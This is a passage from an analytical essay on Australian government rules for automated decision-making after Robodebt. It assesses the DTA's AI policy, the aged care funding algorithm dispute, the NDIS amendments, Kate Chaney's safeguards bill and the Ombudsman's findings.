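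Other parts of the policy support the narrower reading. The register's four technology types are generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision, and none fits a program like Robodebt's. The appendices list the Ombudsman's guide to automated decision-making under a separate heading from the AI frameworks. Even the DTA's power to include uses with elevated risk applies only to AI. On this reading, an agency could build another system like Robodebt without completing an impact assessment, naming an accountable owner or notifying the DTA.

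A modern version of Robodebt might include AI, such as a model that predicts which recipients have under-reported their earnings. The policy would cover that model. The DTA's *Appendix D*, which classifies AI uses, lists risk scoring, benefit determinations and payment adjustments as examples of decision-making. But if the agency defined the use case as choosing whom to review, it could assess the model without examining the income averaging, a fixed calculation done afterwards.

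If the policy did apply to the whole scheme, however, Robodebt would have met four of the five scope criteria, all except a direction from the DTA. The 2015 pilot would not have qualified for the early-experiment exemption, which excludes anything that risks harming people.

The questions about data and testing would have had the best chance of stopping Robodebt. Officials would have had to explain why annual tax figures were suitable for calculating fortnightly entitlements. Averaging would have failed any reasonable test of accuracy, as the department's own 2014 analysis had shown. But the DTA lets the agency choose the test, and a department mainly interested in savings might have measured the money it recovered.

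The legal questions look weaker. DHS could have cited section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act as its authority for automation. The legal problem was that an average did not prove a debt. A careful official might have raised this when considering the general requirements of administrative law, but DSS's lawyers had raised it in 2014 and the scheme went ahead anyway.

The policy's later duties would have created more chances to intervene. DHS would have had to revisit its assessment when it expanded the scheme in 2016, and again when it redesigned the online system in early 2017. The tribunal ruling in March 2017 should have counted as evidence of an AI incident, because the DTA's definition of an incident includes harm from a breach of legal obligations. A board or senior executive would then have had to oversee the repair.

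All of these steps depend on people inside the agency. The AI Review Committee reviews a use mainly when the agency rates its risk as high even after safeguards, and a department that had convinced itself the safeguards worked could rate the risk as medium. A false or incomplete assessment of Robodebt would at least have left a record and a named owner, but it would not have given an outsider the power to stop the debts.

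### The policy and the Commission's recommendations

In recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, the Royal Commission asked the government only to consider a legal framework and an audit body. This table compares those proposals with what the DTA's policy provides. It does not cover how the government has considered them elsewhere.

| What the Commission recommended | Result | What the policy provides |
|---|---|---|
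| A consistent legal framework for automation (17.1) | Not met | A policy for AI, without the force of law |
| A clear path to review (17.1) | Partly met | Advice to notify people and let them challenge AI-influenced actions, with no new right of review |
| Plain-language disclosure of automation and how it works (17.1) | Partly met | A compulsory general statement about AI, which need not explain individual systems |
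| Business rules and algorithms open to independent experts (17.1) | Not met | No duty to publish them; registers stay inside government |
| A body that monitors automated decisions (17.2) | Partly met | Registers and high-risk notices go to the DTA, for AI only |
| Power to audit those decisions (17.2) | Not met | The review committee gives non-binding advice |

Each "partly met" rating applies only to AI. For a system that runs on fixed rules, as Robodebt did, the policy meets none of the six.

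### How much of this came from Robodebt?

The clearest documentary link between the Royal Commission and the AI policy is a short note in the DTA's guidance on notifying people about AI. In it, the DTA says that the Attorney-General's Department is developing a legislative framework for automated decisions in response to the Commission's recommendation 17.1. The DTA was therefore aware of the Commission's report when it wrote the guidance. However, it attributes the legal framework to Robodebt in this note without saying the same of the AI policy.

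In its 2023 response, the government also promised to keep applying the Digital Transformation Agency's *Digital Service Standard* (2023), which sets requirements for designing and running online services, and to consider automated decisions as part of its existing work on AI governance. The first promise makes a DTA standard part of the official response to Robodebt, but that standard is separate from the AI policy. The second is more closely connected to the policy, although the word "existing" shows that the work had begun for other reasons.

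The Digital Transformation Agency did not mention Robodebt in two announcements about version 2.0 of its AI policy. In December 2025 it presented the new version as a way to strengthen public trust and as part of a wider plan for AI in the public service (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). A month later it described the new version as keeping pace with the technology (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026).

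The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper described its options for disclosing automation as consistent with the DTA's policy. Version 1.1 of the policy came first, so any influence on this point may have run from the DTA to the department. By December 2025, the department could have influenced the DTA, whose guidance then used the broad term "administrative action" and covered recommendations as well as final decisions. The guidance also contains the phrase "independent expert scrutiny", which appears in recommendation 17.1. These similarities may reflect influence, but officials working on related policies often share language.

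Resemblance alone is much weaker evidence that Robodebt shaped the policy. Australia's AI Ethics Principles already included accountability, reliability and contestability in 2019, so named owners, testing before launch and a way to challenge decisions may not be lessons from Robodebt, even though they look like them. The main parts of the impact assessment follow those principles almost one by one. In June 2024, federal, state and territory ministers also agreed on a national framework for AI assurance based on the same principles.

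The policy's definition of AI leaves out the kind of program that caused Robodebt, which is hard to reconcile with a main purpose of preventing another Robodebt. A possible explanation, based on the DTA's note on recommendation 17.1, is that the Attorney-General's Department was responsible for rules on automation in general and had not yet produced them.

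## New automated systems and unfinished rules, 2026

In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates federal privacy and freedom of information law, published a review of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four said on their websites that they automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none of the 23 published guidelines or policies on it. The 23 agencies reportedly included Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt.

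Some of the remaining ten agencies may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency can have the power to automate without using it. But the four that did disclose their use of automation were unclear about how they used it. The OAIC recommended that every authorised agency publish the types of automation it uses and the decisions it uses them for, with examples.

The automated systems that revived the comparison with Robodebt in 2026 were publicly known, and the disputes were about how much a program should decide in place of an official.

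### Aged care: a result that assessors cannot change

Support at Home is the federal program that pays for older people's care in their own homes. Since November 2025, an assessor has recorded each applicant's health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm has turned the answers into a funding classification. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the federal auditor, ANAO, describes the classification algorithm as rules-based. The DTA's AI policy therefore probably does not cover that algorithm, for the same reason it would not have covered Robodebt.

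According to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official called an assessment delegate decides the classification under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, but must follow the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. The delegate signs the decision but is not free to make a different one. Robodebt departed from what the law required, whereas the aged care law requires the official to follow the formula, so a person with a poor result has fewer grounds to challenge it in court.

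In its early guidance, the department promised assessors an override, but it removed this before the tool went live, according to Lauren Liao of Aged Care Guide. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended, HelloCare (2026) reports.

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, thought critics had misunderstood how the tool worked. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), he said that qualified people do all the clinical assessments and that the automated part only applies the Aged Care Rules to what they record. A second person then signs off. In an interview from 4 June, which the department also published, Rae said the rules had to apply equitably to everybody. This argument has some merit because funding is limited,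 and if assessors could raise classifications freely, two people with the same needs might receive different amounts depending on who visited them.

Consistent results can still be wrong, however. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines 11 validated tools, each with its own error rate, and that the errors compound. No studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people will use or how they will fare.

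The review figures are clearer evidence of discontent than of error. iTnews reported in July that a Senate inquiry had heard the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November. Coalition MP David Batt's page *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* cites a higher figure from a Senate estimates hearing, 989 requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The two counts may cover different kinds of request. Among the requests for which Liao gives outcomes, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 requests had no legal standing.

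Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. That is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a bad result. A successful review also doesn't necessarily show that the formula was wrong. The independent MP Kate Chaney wrote in her March 2026 policy paper, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, that reviewers could only reassess the person and enter the information again. If she is right, a review can correct a wrong answer on the form but not a bad rule.

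### The Ombudsman's report and the override bill

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in mid-April. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review.

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 of the Royal Commission, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The first finding is more useful because it implies that a department should already be providing review paths, plain-language explanations and open business rules, without waiting for a new law. It is harder to blame one department for the second, since it could not have set up a government-wide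 audit body by itself.

The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, 11 months after launch, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce a result.

The report also helps clarify a dispute about testing. According to Batt's page, the government introduced the tool without a trial, while the department cited 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the tool and the law had changed since those trials. The investigation did not check the algorithm's clinical accuracy or count its wrong results, so nobody outside the department yet has a good estimate of the damage.

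The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The Senate had already passed a bill on the subject by 2 July, over Labor's opposition. HelloCare (2026) identifies it as the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, which the shadow health minister, Anne Ruston, championed. Under the bill, the tool must "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement. According to HelloCare, the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment.

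Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae responded by promising that the government would devise its own solution. The department now lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment, a function that experts called a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Assessors can correct the answers, but the algorithm still sets the classification.

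The override is still only proposed in a bill. In late November, a Senate committee's interim report was still calling for immediate legislative change, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The government has instead promised a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year. The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation for a wider power.

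### Disability support: automating judgement

In aged care, the law replaced the official's judgement with a formula. The 2026 amendments to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability, still require a judgement but allow a computer to make it.

The amending bill lets computer systems make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, the bill's explanatory memorandum says this means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Legally recognising a program's output as a state of mind addresses the missing mental process in *Pintarich*, the case about the automated tax letter. This helps the agency, and may also help applicants, who need a legally recognised decision before they can challenge one.

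In January 2025 the Ombudsman had asked for a ban on this kind of automation. The Attorney-General's Department had not settled the question in its consultation, and Parliament went ahead for the NDIS without a general rule. The Senate passed the bill on 18 August, the House of Representatives passed it the next day, and it received royal assent on 20 August (Weisenberger 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). The bill is now law, although some provisions may start later.

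The government presented the amendments as "Securing the NDIS for Future Generations", the bill's title. Critics accept part of the case for automation. In the speech introducing her own bill, Chaney said automation could help the government deliver the NDIS and welfare at scale and free public servants for cases that need judgement and empathy. However, evaluative determinations are cases that need judgement.

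Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner who co-directs the Human Technology Institute, objected that the bill had weak safeguards against unlawful decisions and would make automated NDIS decisions harder to review. Weisenberger, in a strongly critical article, writes that the legislation removes the right of appeal, but Santow's claim is safer to rely on. Chaney's March paper, drawing on media reports about the tools then in preparation, described a narrower problem: the Administrative Review Tribunal could order the agency to reassess someone and run the program again, but could not set the person's support itself. With that limit, the tribunal would not provide merits review in the usual sense.

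In October the employment department confirmed that some of the most severe automated penalties for job seekers would resume the following week, more than two years after they were suspended, according to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026). The department cited IT changes and improved guidance and training, but advocates said it had not shown how it had dealt with the system's unfair and unlawful decisions.

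### A promise, a bill and a new duty

In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. The framework was one of five AI safety priorities, alongside consumer protection, workplace safety, personal data and the duties of technology providers. This promise mostly repeated one the government had made in 2023. Listing the framework as an AI priority risks leaving out automated systems that don't use AI, and neither Robodebt nor the aged care tool needed AI to cause a dispute.

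No draft of the framework had appeared by early December. The government did release a draft privacy bill, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) invited comments on it until 18 September. The measures in the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) include a right to have data erased and a fair and reasonable test for companies that collect personal information. These measures may matter to people whose data an agency uses, but they do not replace rules on how agencies make decisions.

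Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) describes it as a way to implement recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), from a site that tracks Parliament, lists these main provisions:

- Agencies would assess the risks before automating significant administrative action.
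- People affected would receive notice and a meaningful explanation.
- Officials would be able to override the program in high-risk uses.
- A public register would list the systems.
- The Ombudsman would have review and audit functions.

The bill would also prohibit most automation of discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. This is close to what the Ombudsman wanted but conflicts with the NDIS amendments, unless an exception applied to them. Chaney's policy paper defines automated decisions to include both AI and programs with fixed rules, which avoids the gap in the DTA's policy. It also proposes publishing how each system works, including its weights and the results of pre-launch testing, with limited exceptions for commercial secrets and details that people could use to game the system.

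Seniors' and disability groups backed stronger safeguards. Patricia Sparrow, who heads the Council on the Ageing, said people needed access to "a real person with authority to review and change" a decision. Chaney criticised the government's aged care fix because it applied only to "clearly incorrect" cases and would do nothing for the NDIS or Centrelink.

The bill looks unlikely to pass. OPAX records no stage after Chaney's second reading speech. Labor has a majority in the House, so neither this bill nor the aged care override can pass without government support. Four of Chaney's earlier bills dropped off the House's list of business.

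A narrower duty is already law, through an amendment to the Privacy Act, and begins on 10 December 2026. Organisations that the Act covers, including federal agencies, must give certain information in their privacy policies if they have arranged for a computer program to make or inform decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. The regulator, the OAIC, issued guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

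Because the duty refers to a "computer program", it can cover systems like Robodebt that run on fixed rules. But a privacy policy is a general document and may not explain how a program reached a particular result.

### Individual review and systemic harm

More disclosure and review would help people contest decisions about them. In a 2026 article, Carney considers whether these measures would also stop a faulty system, using a hypothetical flawed program launched after the Robodebt reforms. Carney asks how people would discover the automation, how they could get a review, how one review would lead to action across the system, and whether the government would fix a flaw once someone had exposed it. Carney concludes that the reforms restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but neglected systemic harm.

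The aged care dispute tested the same questions in practice. People knew a program was involved, but for 11 months they could do little to check how it worked. They could get a review, but the reviewer had to use the same formula, so Carney's conclusion about individual review may be too generous where the law fixes the method. According to Chaney, it took complaints, the Ombudsman's investigation and a Senate revolt to make the government act.

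Agencies have differed in whether they accept the Ombudsman's recommendations. Both departments accepted those from the 2025 investigation of job seeker penalties, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). The aged care department did not accept the most important recommendation it received. Giving the Ombudsman audit functions, as Chaney proposes, could help it find faults earlier, but finding them would not force agencies to fix them.

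Carney's preferred measures include new regulatory bodies and active oversight of automation before and after launch. The article notes that tribunal review, court action and public participation before a rule takes effect have all failed against similar welfare systems around the world. That is a reason to doubt that another appeal right would be enough in Australia.

Carney also argues that risk-based frameworks lead agencies to misjudge risk in welfare, and Robodebt gives some support to this view. An error that costs someone a modest amount each fortnight may look minor on a form, yet that person may have no savings to cover it. Agencies that rate their own systems also have a reason to rate the risk low, because a high rating brings more work and delay.

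The case for risk-based rules is that most automation is low-risk. Chaney's examples include calculating a Medicare rebate after a visit to the doctor and telling an official that a visa application is missing details. Requiring a person to check every rebate would slow payments and use staff who could be reviewing harder cases. The paper also warns that too many reviews could burden agencies, and it would exempt some low-risk uses from review rights.

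Chaney's version answers part of Carney's objection because it rates a decision by its effect on the person as well as its complexity. Cancelling a Centrelink payment would count as high-risk however simple the calculation. Tiered rules could work for welfare if the law put decisions to cut, refuse or recover payments in the highest tier. If agencies chose the tier, the rules would depend on the same internal judgement that failed in Robodebt.

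### What the public wants

Chaney bases her claim that the public wants stricter rules on a survey of her electorate, Curtin in Western Australia, which drew 761 responses. More than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 80 per cent supported mandatory rules in legislation. An MP's consultation tends to attract people who already care about the subject, and one electorate cannot represent the country. The Attorney-General's Department's survey of 20 people has the same weakness.

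Nearly 85 per cent of the Curtin respondents wanted people to know when a program had helped to decide their case, and about as many wanted an explanation and a chance of review. Only about 65 per cent wanted details of how each system works to be public. This had the least support of the transparency measures, even in a survey likely to favour reform, and is the closest of them to the Royal Commission's call to open business rules to experts.
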